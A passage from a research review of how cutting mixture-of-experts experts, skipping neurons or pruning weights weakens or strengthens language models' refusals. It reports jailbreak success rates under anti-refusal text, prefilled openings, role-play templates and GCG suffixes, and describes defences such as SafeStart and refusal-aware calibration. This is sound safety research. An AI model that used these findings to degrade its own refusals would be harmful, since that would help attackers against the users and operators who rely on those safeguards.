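Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need 2/3 of the Chosen Experts*, lowered $k$ in nine models without retraining them. (This is not the group that searched for safety neurons.) With two thirds of the usual experts, rounded up, the models kept an average of 98.8% of their performance on eleven benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, programming and reasoning, none of which tests refusal.

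Scores fell much further when models used even fewer experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B kept 73.6% of its mathematics and programming score with three of its usual eight experts per token, and 13.5% with two. GPT-OSS-20B, which normally uses four, kept 96.3% with two and 6.0% with one. Scores on knowledge questions fell less in most models, as they did with neuron skipping in Llama-3-8B.

Training a model with varying numbers of experts per token can make it more tolerant of using fewer at inference. In *Training Matryoshka Mixture-of-Experts for Elastic Inference-Time Expert Utilization* (2025), models trained with a fixed number of experts did best at that number and much worse with fewer, while models trained over a range performed well with anywhere from one to six. *Smoothing the Top-k Exposure Boundary for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) similarly found that training with 6 to 10 experts beat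 training with exactly 8 at every number tested. Such training might also make refusal less sensitive to using fewer experts, but that would need to be tested separately.

### Refusal with the recommended cut

*SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo et al., 2026) tested how the two-thirds setting affects refusal, using 472 harmful requests, 159 from HarmBench and 313 from StrongREJECT. Each model received every request in plain form, with added text telling it not to refuse, and with added text telling it how to begin its answer. Llama Guard judged the replies.

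The table gives the attack success rate with the text against refusing, before and after the cut. The last three columns give changes in percentage points.

| Model | Experts per token | Renormalises | Attack success rate | Plain requests | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 4 → 3 | No | 46.6% → 65.0% | 0.0 | −0.6 | −2.4 |
| OLMoE | 8 → 6 | No | 24.2% → 33.7% | −0.6 | −0.7 | −2.7 |
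| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 → 4 | No | 43.6% → 50.2% | +3.4 | −1.8 | −1.5 |
| Qwen2-57B | 8 → 6 | No | 45.3% → 47.7% | +0.4 | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 6 → 4 | No | 37.5% → 36.9% | 0.0 | −1.3 | −3.5 |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 6 → 4 | Yes | 41.7% → 42.6% | +0.8 | −1.6 | −2.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4 → 3 | Yes | 6.6% → 5.9% | −0.6 | – | – |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 → 6 | Yes | 10.0% → 5.7% | 0.0 | −1.8 | −0.7 |
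| Moonlight-16B | 6 → 4 | Yes | 86.9% → 81.6% | −4.9 | −0.8 | −2.7 |

Refusal weakened significantly in the first three models and strengthened significantly in Qwen3 and Moonlight. When the researchers reran the seven unmodified models from their main test with the requests in a different order, the rate changed by at most 2.75 points.

The Qwen1.5-MoE result is the best direct evidence so far that refusal can fail before general ability does. The refusal and accuracy figures come from the same model in its own chat format, unlike those in the TEAL test. MMLU fell by about 1% of its original value and GSM8K by 4%, while 101 replies turned from safe to harmful and 14 from harmful to safe. A check for repetitive text found none in the 101 replies that became harmful.

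Lost accuracy alone does not explain the rise. A 4-bit version of Qwen1.5-MoE with all its experts lost more accuracy than the version with three experts, yet the rate at which it answered harmful requests was 8.5 points lower.

Human judgement supports the finding for Qwen1.5-MoE but is inconclusive for DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Two annotators, who did not know which version had written each reply, found a rise of about 13.6 points in clearly harmful answers from Qwen1.5-MoE. Llama Guard's figure was higher, at 18.4 points, because it counted most vague or partial answers as harmful too. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the annotators found a rise of about 2.5 points, which could be due to chance.

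Replies to plain requests were much safer. Qwen1.5-MoE's number of harmful replies to these requests stayed the same, although 14 replies became harmful and 14 became safe. Halving $k$ from its trained value did more damage, raising OLMoE's attack success rate from 24.2% to 60.2% with the text against refusing and from 3.4% to 8.3% on plain requests.

All five models that do not renormalise gave significantly more harmful answers at one of the reduced settings. Of the four models that renormalise, only Qwen3 gave significantly more, when it used two of its eight experts. At that setting it solved 3% of GSM8K problems, and nearly half of the replies that Llama Guard newly marked as harmful were repetitive nonsense. The share of Qwen3's answers marked as harmful rose by 24.8 points according to Llama Guard but fell by 4.7 points according to the HarmBench classifier.

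Renormalisation seems to partly explain this split. Ling-lite's attack success rate rose by 0.8 points with renormalisation and by 5.7 points when the researchers made the same cut without it. In the three affected models, reducing the total weight was enough to weaken refusal even when every expert still ran. Qwen1.5-MoE also refused less often when the researchers removed an expert but kept the total weight unchanged, so for that model the missing expert's contribution mattered too.

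The share of experts removed can be a poor guide to the risk. LExI, a method that gives each layer its own fixed number of experts, raised Qwen1.5-MoE's attack success rate by 16.1 points when it removed 17% of the experts and by 2.2 points when it removed half. An operator cannot assume that a mild setting is safe because a stronger one passed a refusal test.

### The damage begins in the prompt

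To find out when refusal fails, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues compared each reply with the original model's reply to the same request. In Qwen1.5-MoE, 92 of the 101 replies that turned harmful already differed at the first token.

They then used fewer experts only while the model read the prompt and chose its first token, and let the original model write the rest. This reproduced 91% of the rise in harmful answers for Qwen1.5-MoE and 62% for OLMoE. When they did the reverse, using the original model for the prompt and first token and fewer experts for the rest, at most 0.9 points of the rise remained in any of the three affected models. Nearly all of OLMoE's rise came from using fewer experts on the prompt tokens before the last one. These tokens accounted for about 40% of Qwen1.5-MoE's rise, and the computation at the last prompt token, which produces the first token of the reply, also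 mattered.

This is consistent with the finding of Hu and colleagues that refusal builds up while the model reads. It also helps explain why different ways of choosing experts had such different effects:

- Threshold skipping drops experts whose weight is well below the top expert's. At the last prompt token of requests to Qwen1.5-MoE, it kept 3.4 experts on average, and the attack success rate did not rise.
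- Top-p routing keeps experts until their combined weight reaches a set total. It kept only 2.4 experts at that token, and the rate rose by 30.1 points.

Both rules kept just under three experts per token on average while the model generated answers to ordinary arithmetic questions. Top-p routing also lowered the GSM8K score by 7.9 points, so part of its effect may be general damage to the model.

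Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also measured each prompt's position along the refusal direction before and after removing experts. The TEAL experiments did not include this test. Removing experts moved almost every refused request towards the harmless side. Restoring the internal state's original position along this direction removed 97% of the first-token effect in Qwen1.5-MoE and 71% in OLMoE, while the same correction along random directions did not remove it.

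Refusals were more likely to fail when the original model had been less confident in the first token of its reply. In Qwen1.5-MoE, using fewer experts overturned 70% of the least confident third of refusals and 13% of the most confident third. In OLMoE, it overturned 28% and 4%. The requests that the model went on to answer had moved no further than those it still refused. These results support the earlier prediction that narrow refusals would fail first.

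### Running all the experts at the start

The remedy, also called SafeStart, uses the trained number of experts where refusal is most sensitive and fewer afterwards:

1. The model reads the whole prompt with all $k$ experts per token.
2. It generates the first eight tokens of the reply, again with all $k$.
3. From the ninth token on, the router still selects $k$ experts, but the software drops the lowest-ranked ones and does not load their weights.
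4. The model keeps the attention data it stored during the first two steps, so later tokens still draw on an undisturbed reading of the request.

The table compares the ordinary cut with SafeStart at the two-thirds setting, using the text against refusing. The extra test used 889 other requests, with the analysis fixed in advance. The speed figures are for generating eight replies at once on an RTX A6000 graphics card.

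| Model | Change in attack success: cut / SafeStart | Extra test: cut / SafeStart | Faster generation: cut / SafeStart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | +18.4 / −0.6 | +21.4 / +0.6 | 15.8% / 15.9% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | +6.6 / +0.6 | +5.8 / +2.6 | 27.4% / 23.4% |
| OLMoE | +9.5 / +1.3 | +10.3 / +0.8 | 16.0% / 15.0% |

The researchers' standard was to rule out a rise of 3 points or more. In the extra test, SafeStart met this standard for Qwen1.5-MoE and OLMoE but not for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where it removed just over half of the rise. Across the three models, protecting only the first token removed 81% of the rise, while protecting the first eight removed 89% to 90%, a modest but useful improvement.

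SafeStart saves no time reading the prompt, so the first token arrives no sooner than in the original model. It loses little of the speedup after that, because most of a typical reply comes after the eighth token. With half the experts, it generated text 38 to 44% faster than the original models and lost about half as much GSM8K accuracy as the ordinary cut.

These speeds depend on how many requests the server handles at once. With eight requests, the original Qwen1.5-MoE loads about 22 of its 60 experts per layer at each step, and the version with three experts per token loads about 18. With 128 requests, both load nearly all 60, and using three experts per token makes generation only 1% faster. An operator with that much traffic would weaken refusal for almost no speedup. When requests arrived at random and traffic was moderate, SafeStart kept 60 to 65% of the time saved per token for Qwen1.5-MoE.

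Protecting the opening of an answer helps less when the decision to refuse comes later. When the added text dictated how Ling-lite's answer should begin, the attack success rate rose by 12.5 points with SafeStart and by 6.8 with the ordinary cut. The model may have produced the dictated words while SafeStart was protecting the opening, then had fewer experts when it might have stopped. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested only single requests to models with at most 57 billion parameters and did not test attacks designed to defeat SafeStart.

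### Whether refusal sits in a few experts

If a few experts produced refusal, an operator could preserve it by always keeping those experts. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026) looked for such experts in GPT-OSS-20B, Mixtral and OLMoE. They measured how much each model's behaviour changed when they suppressed the refusal signal in a whole layer's output, then how much of that change they could reproduce with the signal from one expert.

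A single expert recovered 78% of the effect on average when the researchers chose the layer and token position that worked best, and 54% when they used the location chosen for the whole layer. At that location, one expert recovered between 95% and 100% in OLMoE, but only 1% in Mixtral when the prompt began with detailed safety instructions.

The researchers got the 78% figure by searching many experts for the one that worked best, and the signals in different experts may overlap, so the figure does not mean that one expert produces 78% of refusals. Their intervention also acted on tokens for which the router had not selected that expert, so it doesn't show what would happen if the model skipped the expert.

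Part of the refusal signal also bypasses the experts, because each layer passes on its attention output and the internal state from earlier layers. This part seems to matter more when the prompt begins with safety instructions. At the fixed location, signals from the experts recovered 76% of the effect without such instructions but only 46% with them. Removing experts may therefore do less harm to refusals that depend on an operator's written instructions than to those learned in training, although Marbut and colleagues did not test this.

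The router's behaviour was also an unreliable guide to which experts matter. Earlier studies used the term "safety experts" for those that run more often on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. In Mixtral and OLMoE, the refusal signals of these experts worked no better than those of other experts chosen at random. They worked better in GPT-OSS-20B, but the four selected experts in that model have almost equal weights, with the top one only 1.1 times the fourth, so counting only the top expert is misleading. Dropping the fourth removes nearly a quarter of the total weight, and the SafeStart tests found no significant change in that model's refusals.

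These findings suggest that refusal is spread unevenly over many experts and other parts of the model, so a list of experts to keep would probably miss some of it. The findings are also consistent with the large effect in Qwen1.5-MoE, because cutting $k$ from four to three removes one expert from every layer for every token, and many small losses can add up.

### How far the result carries over to neuron skipping

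A router and a learned neuron predictor both choose what to skip before the model computes it, so both can omit something that would have responded strongly to a harmful request. But engineers train the router together with the experts, whereas they add a predictor to a finished model. A perfect predictor in a ReLU model would also leave refusal unchanged, while lowering $k$ removes part of the output even with a perfect router, because the dropped experts would have contributed to it. The size of the effect in Qwen1.5-MoE is therefore weak evidence of how often Deja Vu or PowerInfer would turn a refusal into an answer.

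The way refusal failed may carry over better to neuron skipping. Any skipping method that disturbs the model's internal state could move its representation of harmful requests closer to that of harmless ones, overturning the least confident refusals. Neuron skipping also resembles the models that do not renormalise, because it usually removes contributions without scaling up the rest. If that similarity matters, scaling up the remaining contributions to compensate might preserve some refusals, but nobody appears to have tried this with skipped neurons.

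SafeStart's results also suggest that methods that process the prompt with every neuron, such as CoreInfer and TEAL in normal use, should be safer than those that skip neurons at that stage, such as Probe Pruning. Processing the full prompt this way already protects the first response token, which was enough to remove most of the damage in the expert tests. TEAL's results on Llama are a reason for caution, however, because they came from plain requests, which the recommended cut in experts barely affected in most models. The TEAL test may have skipped neurons while processing the prompt too, or dropping small activations may harm refusal in a different way. Running TEAL with every neuron active for the prompt and the first eight response tokens, then comparing its refusals with those under full skipping, would help separate these explanations.

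## Permanent pruning and refusal

Researchers have measured refusal more often after static pruning, which permanently removes weights, than in models that skip neurons. The results seem to conflict, since pruning made some models refuse more and others much less.

### How pruning methods choose weights

Magnitude pruning, the simplest method, removes the weights closest to zero in each matrix. But a small weight can matter if it multiplies a large input. Wanda, a method from 2023, therefore scores each weight by its size times the size of its input:

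$$S_{ij}=|W_{ij}|\cdot\lVert X_j\rVert_2.$$

$W_{ij}$ is the weight from input $j$ to output $i$, and $\lVert X_j\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared values of input $j$ over all calibration tokens. Wanda removes the lowest-scoring weights separately for each output. The table shows Wanda applied to a made-up matrix with four inputs and two outputs.

| Input | Size on calibration text | Weight to output 1 | Weight to output 2 | Wanda score, output 1 | Wanda score, output 2 |
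|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.3 | −1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

At 50% sparsity, magnitude pruning keeps both weights from input 2 because they are the largest in the matrix. Wanda keeps only the weights from inputs 1 and 3, so input 2 no longer affects the matrix's output.

Suppose output 2 is the refusal direction and input 2 comes from a neuron active mainly on harmful requests. An ordinary token produces the inputs (2, 0, 1, 0.2), and a token in a harmful request produces (2, 3, 1, 0.2).

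| Matrix | Output 2, ordinary token | Output 2, harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Magnitude pruning | −0.2 | 8.8 |
| Wanda, ordinary calibration text | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Wanda, calibration text with harmful requests | 0.6 | 9.6 |

Wanda with ordinary calibration text is the most accurate on the ordinary token but loses nearly all of the refusal signal. In the last row, harmful requests in the calibration text raise the size of input 2 from 0.5 to 3, so Wanda keeps that input's weights. The effect should be less extreme in real models, which spread refusal over many neurons.

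SparseGPT, the third common method, scores a weight by

$$\frac{W_{ij}^2}{\big[(X^{\top}X+\lambda I)^{-1}\big]_{jj}},$$

where $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. If the inputs are uncorrelated and $\lambda$ is zero, this is the square of the Wanda score and gives the same ranking. SparseGPT also works through the matrix in blocks of columns and adjusts the surviving weights after each one, to make up for those it removed.

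All three methods can remove weights anywhere in a matrix, but this does little to speed up the model. NVIDIA chips can run a model faster when its weights follow a stricter pattern called 2:4, in which two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, but this pattern reduces accuracy more.

### Llama 2 refused more after mild pruning

Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, found that pruning can strengthen refusal. They wrote 225 harmful tasks in five categories, including misinformation and cybercrime, and put each into ten jailbreak templates, which wrap a request in role play or a claim of special permission. They sent the resulting 2,250 prompts to three seven-billion-parameter chat models, before and after using Wanda to remove 10%, 20% or 30% of the weights in the attention layers.

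Llama-2-7B-chat refused most often at 20% sparsity, with refusal rates up by an average of 8.5% across the categories. At 30% it refused less often than the unpruned model. Vicuna 1.3 improved moderately. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which refused least before pruning, hardly changed.

Incoherent output can't explain the gain, because the judge counted irrelevant or inadequate answers as successes for the attacker. Pruning did little general damage. At 20% sparsity, Llama 2's MMLU score fell from 48.3% to 47.5%, its GSM8K score fell from 19.7% to 18.2%, and its perplexity rose from 6.94 to 7.16. The judge, a version of GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on 150 labelled replies, agreed with people on all 59 replies in a validation set. By the rule of three, its true error rate could still be about 5%.

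Two further tests add little support. When Hasan and colleagues put AdvBench requests into their templates, the unpruned Llama 2 failed to refuse 21 of 5,720 prompts, compared with 14 at 20% sparsity and 25 at 30%. These differences are small enough to be chance. They also ran the GCG attack on ten requests, and it succeeded four times against the unpruned model, never at 30% sparsity, and four times at 40%. They report the result at 30% as statistically significant, but one such result is not surprising with ten requests and four sparsity levels.

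Their explanation is that pruning acts as regularisation, meaning that it removes detail the model has learned too specifically and so helps it cope with unusual prompts. To test this, they measured how much of the attention from the tokens of the harmful task, $T$, goes to other tokens of the task instead of to the surrounding template:

$$\frac{\sum_{i\in T}\sum_{j\in T}\alpha_{ij}}{\sum_{i\in T}\sum_{j}\alpha_{ij}},$$

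where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention that token $i$ pays to token $j$. This share peaked at 20% sparsity, as refusal did. The pruned model also found the templates less predictable than the original did, even when both found the bare task equally predictable.

This evidence fits the explanation but does not establish it. The attention measure and the refusal rate rise and fall together over only four sparsity levels, and both could be side effects of some other change. Pruning may instead have made the model slightly worse at following elaborate instructions, including the instruction to drop its rules, which the benchmarks did not test. One published reply counts against this alternative, because the pruned model kept the "KEVIN" label that the template demanded and still declined to recommend drug combinations.

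The gain was largest when Hasan and colleagues pruned only the attention layers. Pruning the feed-forward blocks, where most neuron skipping happens, gave a smaller gain.

### Half the weights removed

In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) studied models that an attacker has altered to misbehave once pruned. For comparison, they also pruned five unaltered chat models. They sent each model 300 harmful requests, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the replies. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

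| Pruning | Harmful replies | GSM8K (arithmetic) | HumanEval (programming) | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 80.1% | 68.9% | 71.2% |
| Magnitude, 20% | 8.0% | 78.9% | 58.5% | 68.2% |
| Wanda, 20% | 9.3% | 79.6% | 67.1% | 70.4% |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 17.3% | 68.5% | 33.5% | 58.1% |
| Wanda, 50% | 22.0% | 63.3% | 37.8% | 57.0% |
| Wanda, 2:4 | 29.0% | 33.9% | 4.9% | 37.6% |
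| Magnitude, 50% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 24.6% |

The rise from 7.7% to 9.3% is a difference of only five replies and could be due to chance. At 50% sparsity, Wanda and SparseGPT more than doubled the number of harmful replies, but they also cut the model's programming score by about half.

After magnitude pruning at 50%, the model gives fewer harmful replies than before, but it can no longer solve any of the arithmetic or programming problems, so it probably could not write a usable harmful answer either. Llama-3.1-8B's harmful replies also fall, from 7.3% to 4.7%, while its GSM8K score drops from 69.9% to zero.

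Among the other models, pruning to 50% sparsity with Wanda raised the rate of harmful replies from 7.3% to 16.3% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 43.7% to 53.3% for Mistral-7B, but only from 0% to 1.7% for Gemma-2-9B and from 3.0% to 3.7% for OLMo-2-7B. OLMo lost nearly a fifth of its average accuracy but refused almost as reliably as before. The larger Qwen models did better than the smaller one at this setting. The 14B and 32B models gave harmful replies to 3.7% and 6.7% of requests, compared with 22.0% for the 7B model.

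At 20% sparsity, none of the three methods changed the rate of harmful replies by more than 1.7 points in any of the five models. Accuracy sometimes fell before that rate changed much. Magnitude pruning at this level cut OLMo's GSM8K score from 76.9% to 55.0%, while its rate of harmful replies went from 3.0% to 2.7%.

### Whole layers removed

*What Breaks and What Comes Back* reports the largest loss of refusal. In it, Dhoka and colleagues removed entire layers from four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. They chose the layers that changed the internal state least, measured by one minus the cosine similarity between a layer's input and output. Two models each lost 2 of 16 layers, SmolLM2 lost 4 of 24 and Qwen2.5-1.5B lost 7 of 28.

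The models refused between 66% and 97% of 100 unsafe prompts from XSTest before pruning, and between 29% and 51% afterwards. They lost much more of their ability at arithmetic and function calling (writing correct commands for other software), keeping at most 7% of their original arithmetic scores and at most 5% of their function-calling scores.

The drop in refusal also overstates the increase in danger. Dhoka and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if its opening contained one of 27 phrases, and they did not check whether the other replies were harmful or nonsense.

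They then retrained the pruned models on about a million tokens, divided equally among six kinds of data. One kind was harmful and harmless prompts, paired with the original model's replies as the answers to copy. The safety score, which averages the refusal rate on unsafe prompts and the answer rate on harmless ones, returned to 96–104% of its original level in all four models. Arithmetic recovered to only 15–38%.

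Retraining also restored the original model's faults. Qwen's over-refusal, which had been 51%, was 59% after this retraining and 52% after a longer run with 4.48 million tokens. The retrained Qwen model mentioned in the first section, which refused far fewer prompts of both kinds, was trained on a mixture with no safety data. Its safety score was 72%, close to the original's 73%, because the gain on harmless prompts offset the loss on unsafe ones.

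### Requests that change sides

A small change in the overall refusal rate can hide many changes on individual requests, much as Hooker and colleagues found with images. In *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that looked for safety neurons in models for text and images, sent 100 harmful prompts to six chat models before and after magnitude pruning. They report how many outcomes changed and how many of those changes were lost refusals, so the rest are new refusals. The table gives the results at 20% sparsity.

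| Model | Refusals lost | Refusals gained | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14 | 10 | −4 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 | 4 | +2 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7 | 2 | −5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 7 | +3 |
| Mistral-7B | 7 | 5 | −2 |

Three of the six models in Li and colleagues' study refused more often after pruning, so the counts do not support their conclusion that pruning makes the mechanism behind refusal collapse. It looks more like pruning changed the responses to borderline requests in both directions, with some newly refused and others newly answered. That still matters to an operator, because refusing one more harmful request does not make up for answering another that the model used to refuse.

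Their method of detecting refusals is also crude. It counts any reply containing a word such as "illegal", "dangerous" or "sorry" as a refusal, so a harmful answer with a warning attached would pass as safe. Different wording alone could therefore explain some of the changes.

### Why the results disagree

Much of the conflict disappears once the studies are set side by side.

| What pruning removed | Requests | Effect |
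|---|---|---|
| 20% of attention weights, Wanda | Disguised | Llama 2 refused more, Mistral about the same |
| 20% of weights, three methods | Plain | Harmful replies changed by at most 1.7 points in five models |
| 20% of weights, magnitude | Plain | Refusals changed by −5 to +3 per 100 in six models |
| 50% of weights, Wanda | Plain | Harmful replies rose by 0.7 to 14.3 points in five models |
| 12.5% to 25% of layers | Unsafe XSTest prompts | Refusals fell from 66–97% to 29–51% in four models |

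Removing a fifth of the weights has little net effect on how often models refuse plainly worded harmful requests. The gain in Llama 2 appeared with disguised requests, where the original model had more room to improve. Removing half the weights or whole layers does much more damage, weakening refusal along with other abilities. The percentages for weights and layers are not comparable, because removing a fifth of the weights takes out the least important ones, while removing a layer takes out its important weights too.

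How firmly a model refuses at the start also matters. Gemma and OLMo answered almost no harmful requests before pruning and few afterwards. Hasan and colleagues likewise saw the largest benefit in the model that had refused most. But initial safety does not explain everything, since Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B started with similar rates and ended about six points apart after 50% pruning with Wanda.

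Finally, the studies score incoherent replies differently. Hasan and colleagues' test counts them as successes for the attacker, a judge that looks for harmful content probably counts them as safe, and a check for refusal phrases counts them as lost refusals.

Composite scores can hide this kind of damage too. In *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) pruned Llama-3.1-8B with Wanda and averaged its scores for ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness. The average was about 55% with both ordinary Wanda and the 2:4 pattern, but switching from ordinary Wanda to 2:4 lowered the ethics score from 77% to 60% and raised the fairness score from 32% to 72%. The more heavily damaged model seems unlikely to have become that much fairer.

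None of these results clearly shows refusal failing first. Under ordinary pruning, arithmetic and programming usually suffer at least as early.

### Calibration data and the refusal direction

In *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chhabra and Khalili tested whether the text used to calibrate Wanda affects refusal. They used Wanda to remove half the weights of two Llama chat models, calibrating it on either harmful requests with refusals or ordinary instructions with safety-related prompts filtered out. They then tested each model on 100 other AdvBench requests, with and without an optimised suffix like those of the GCG attack.

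The table also gives the cosine similarity between each pruned model's refusal direction and the original's.

| Model and calibration data | Attack success, plain | Attack success, with suffix | Similarity of refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, unpruned | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| Llama-3-8B, refusals | 1% | 4% | 0.73 |
| Llama-3-8B, ordinary instructions | 4% | 13% | 0.90 |
| Llama-2-7B, unpruned | 16% | 9% | 1 |
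| Llama-2-7B, refusals | 17% | 13% | 0.35 |
| Llama-2-7B, ordinary instructions | 17% | 24% | 0.54 |
| Llama-2-7B, magnitude pruning (no calibration) | 60% | 35% | 0.34 |

When requests had suffixes, calibrating on refusals prevented most of the damage in both models. The difference for Llama 3 was only nine requests in a hundred, but it was in the same direction as the other model's. Calibrating on refusals lowered scores on five benchmarks by less than two points on average. The calibration requests came from the same collection as the test requests, so the results may somewhat overstate the benefit for other kinds of request.

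Llama 2's high rate on plain requests is probably related to the prompt format, since Chhabra and Khalili sent those requests without the markers that Llama 2's format puts around a user's message. This is another reason to repeat Zhang and colleagues' TEAL test in the model's own format.

The refusal direction in each pruned model was the most effective of many candidates, each calculated by subtracting the average internal state on harmless prompts from the average on harmful ones at a particular layer and token position. A single direction still controlled refusal after pruning, as in the original models, but its best location often changed. In Llama 2, for example, magnitude pruning moved it from layer 14 to layer 12 and from the last token to an earlier one. Quantization left the direction almost unchanged, with a similarity to the original of at least 0.99.

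Chhabra and Khalili conclude that this shift explains why pruning harms safety more than quantization does. The comparison between calibration sets casts doubt on that, because in both models the direction moved further when Wanda was calibrated on refusals, yet those versions refused more reliably. A low similarity may also partly reflect measuring the two directions at different layers and tokens. It seems more important that the pruned model still produces a strong signal along its own direction than that this direction closely matches the original.

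Their repair, called AIRD, strengthens the output along the original direction. In the layer where that direction was found, it replaces each matrix $W$ that writes to the internal state with

$$W_{\text{new}}=W+\alpha\,r\,r^{\top}W,$$

where $r$ is the original refusal direction at its full length and $\alpha$ is 0.01 or 0.02. For any input, this multiplies the part of the output that lies along $r$ by $1+\alpha\lVert r\rVert^2$ and leaves the rest unchanged. If $r$ had length 5 and $\alpha$ were 0.01, that part would grow by a quarter.

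AIRD therefore amplifies whatever refusal signal the pruned layer still produces. It cannot replace a signal that pruning removed entirely, and it did not return the pruned model's own refusal direction to where it was before pruning, so the gains were partial. For the models calibrated on ordinary instructions, it reduced the success rate of attacks with suffixes by a relative 17% in Llama 3 and 41% in Llama 2. That would bring the rates to about 11% and 14%, compared with 1% and 9% for the unpruned models. Benchmark scores barely changed, but they would not reveal an increase in over-refusal, which amplifying the refusal signal could plausibly cause.

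### Pruning that targets harmful answers

Wei and colleagues made Llama 2 answer harmful requests by removing a chosen 3% of its weights. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, did the reverse, and also removed about 3%. They first collected safe and unsafe replies from the model they wanted to prune. They then computed a Wanda score for each weight on each set, counting only the tokens of the reply, and divided one by the other:

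$$I=\frac{S_{\text{unsafe}}}{S_{\text{safe}}+\epsilon}.$$

Both scores contain the size of the weight, so it almost cancels out as long as the constant $\epsilon$ is small, leaving a measure of how much more active the weight's input is in unsafe replies than in safe ones. All the weights that carry one neuron's output onward then have nearly the same score, so in the feed-forward blocks the method should come close to removing whole neurons.

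The software prunes one matrix at a time, recalculates the scores, and compares several sequences of removals. For Mistral-7B, this lowered the share of unsafe replies from 22.8% to 1.17%. The success rate of the GCG attack fell from 53.2% to 17.5%, and three other attacks also became much less effective. But over-refusal rose from 22.7% to 46.0%, and the score for general usefulness fell from 8.07 to 7.13 out of 10. In two larger Mistral models, over-refusal rose less, by about 8 percentage points each.

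Choosing the matrices carefully was essential. Si and colleagues' careful version pruned only the last matrix in each attention block and the last in each feed-forward block. When they instead removed 3% of the weights evenly in a single pass, usefulness fell to 2.70 and 11.2% of replies were still unsafe.

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, needed far fewer weights. They estimated how removing each weight would change the probability of a harmful reply, using

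$$I=W\cdot\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial W},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is lower when the model finds the harmful reply more likely. A negative score means that the weight supports the harmful reply. They selected the weights with the strongest negative scores, left out any that also mattered for harmless tasks, and removed the rest. These made up 0.0005% to 0.001% of the model, or about 40,000 to 80,000 weights in Llama-3.1-8B.

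The pruned models gave far fewer usable harmful answers, even when the attacker wrote the start of the answer. When Orgad and colleagues also disabled refusal, the models often produced incoherent text instead of complying with harmful requests. This suggests that pruning had weakened the models' ability to write harmful answers, not just made them refuse more. Removing random weights of similar size did not have this effect. The pruned models kept most of their other abilities, though they followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests.

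Pruning weights selected using one type of harm, such as malware, also reduced harmful answers of other types, such as hate speech. The separation between harmful answers and ordinary abilities was much clearer in models trained to refuse. Mistral-7B-Instruct, which lacks explicit safety training, showed no such separation once refusal had been disabled.

These two studies suggest another possible reason why ordinary pruning has no consistent effect on safety. Some weights support refusal and others support harmful answers. A pruning rule designed to preserve general accuracy takes neither into account, so it may remove more of the first kind in one model and more of the second in another. This could explain Hasan and colleagues' gain in Llama 2, although they did not examine which weights they had removed.

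### From missing weights to skipped neurons

In the example at the start of this section, a threshold of 1.5 would keep inputs 1 and 2 for the harmful request, because their values are 2 and 3. Output 2 would then be 9.6, close to the dense value of 10.0, whereas Wanda with ordinary calibration text gave 1.2. The choice of calibration data should therefore matter less for a threshold than for Wanda.

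A learned predictor is closer to Wanda in this respect. If training on ordinary text, where input 2 is nearly always inactive, leads the predictor to skip that input, output 2 falls to 1.0. Chhabra and Khalili's result is therefore a reason to include refusals in the data used to train a predictor or to build fixed sets of neurons such as NeuroPrefetcher's stock patterns, but it does not show how much this would help.

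Pruning also removes weights before the model reads the prompt, and in the expert experiments most of the damage began while the model was reading it. In this respect, pruning is a harsher test than skipping neurons only during generation.

A permanently pruned model is simpler to retrain than one with dynamic sparsity, because the missing parts are always the same and the remaining weights can be trained to compensate. With dynamic sparsity, the missing neurons change from token to token, so the model would have to be trained with skipping turned on. But after permanent pruning, the operator can't send suspect prompts to the dense model without keeping a copy of it.

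Dynamic methods such as TEAL may not be safer than permanent pruning. After Wanda removed half its weights, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 16.3% of requests and lost a third of its average accuracy. When TEAL dropped only 25% of activations, the same model gave harmful replies to 28.9% of requests, although perplexity barely changed. The two experiments used different requests, prompt formats and judges, so these figures cannot be compared directly. If the gap persisted when all three were the same, it would mean that dropping small activations harms refusal in a way that experiments with permanent pruning do not show.
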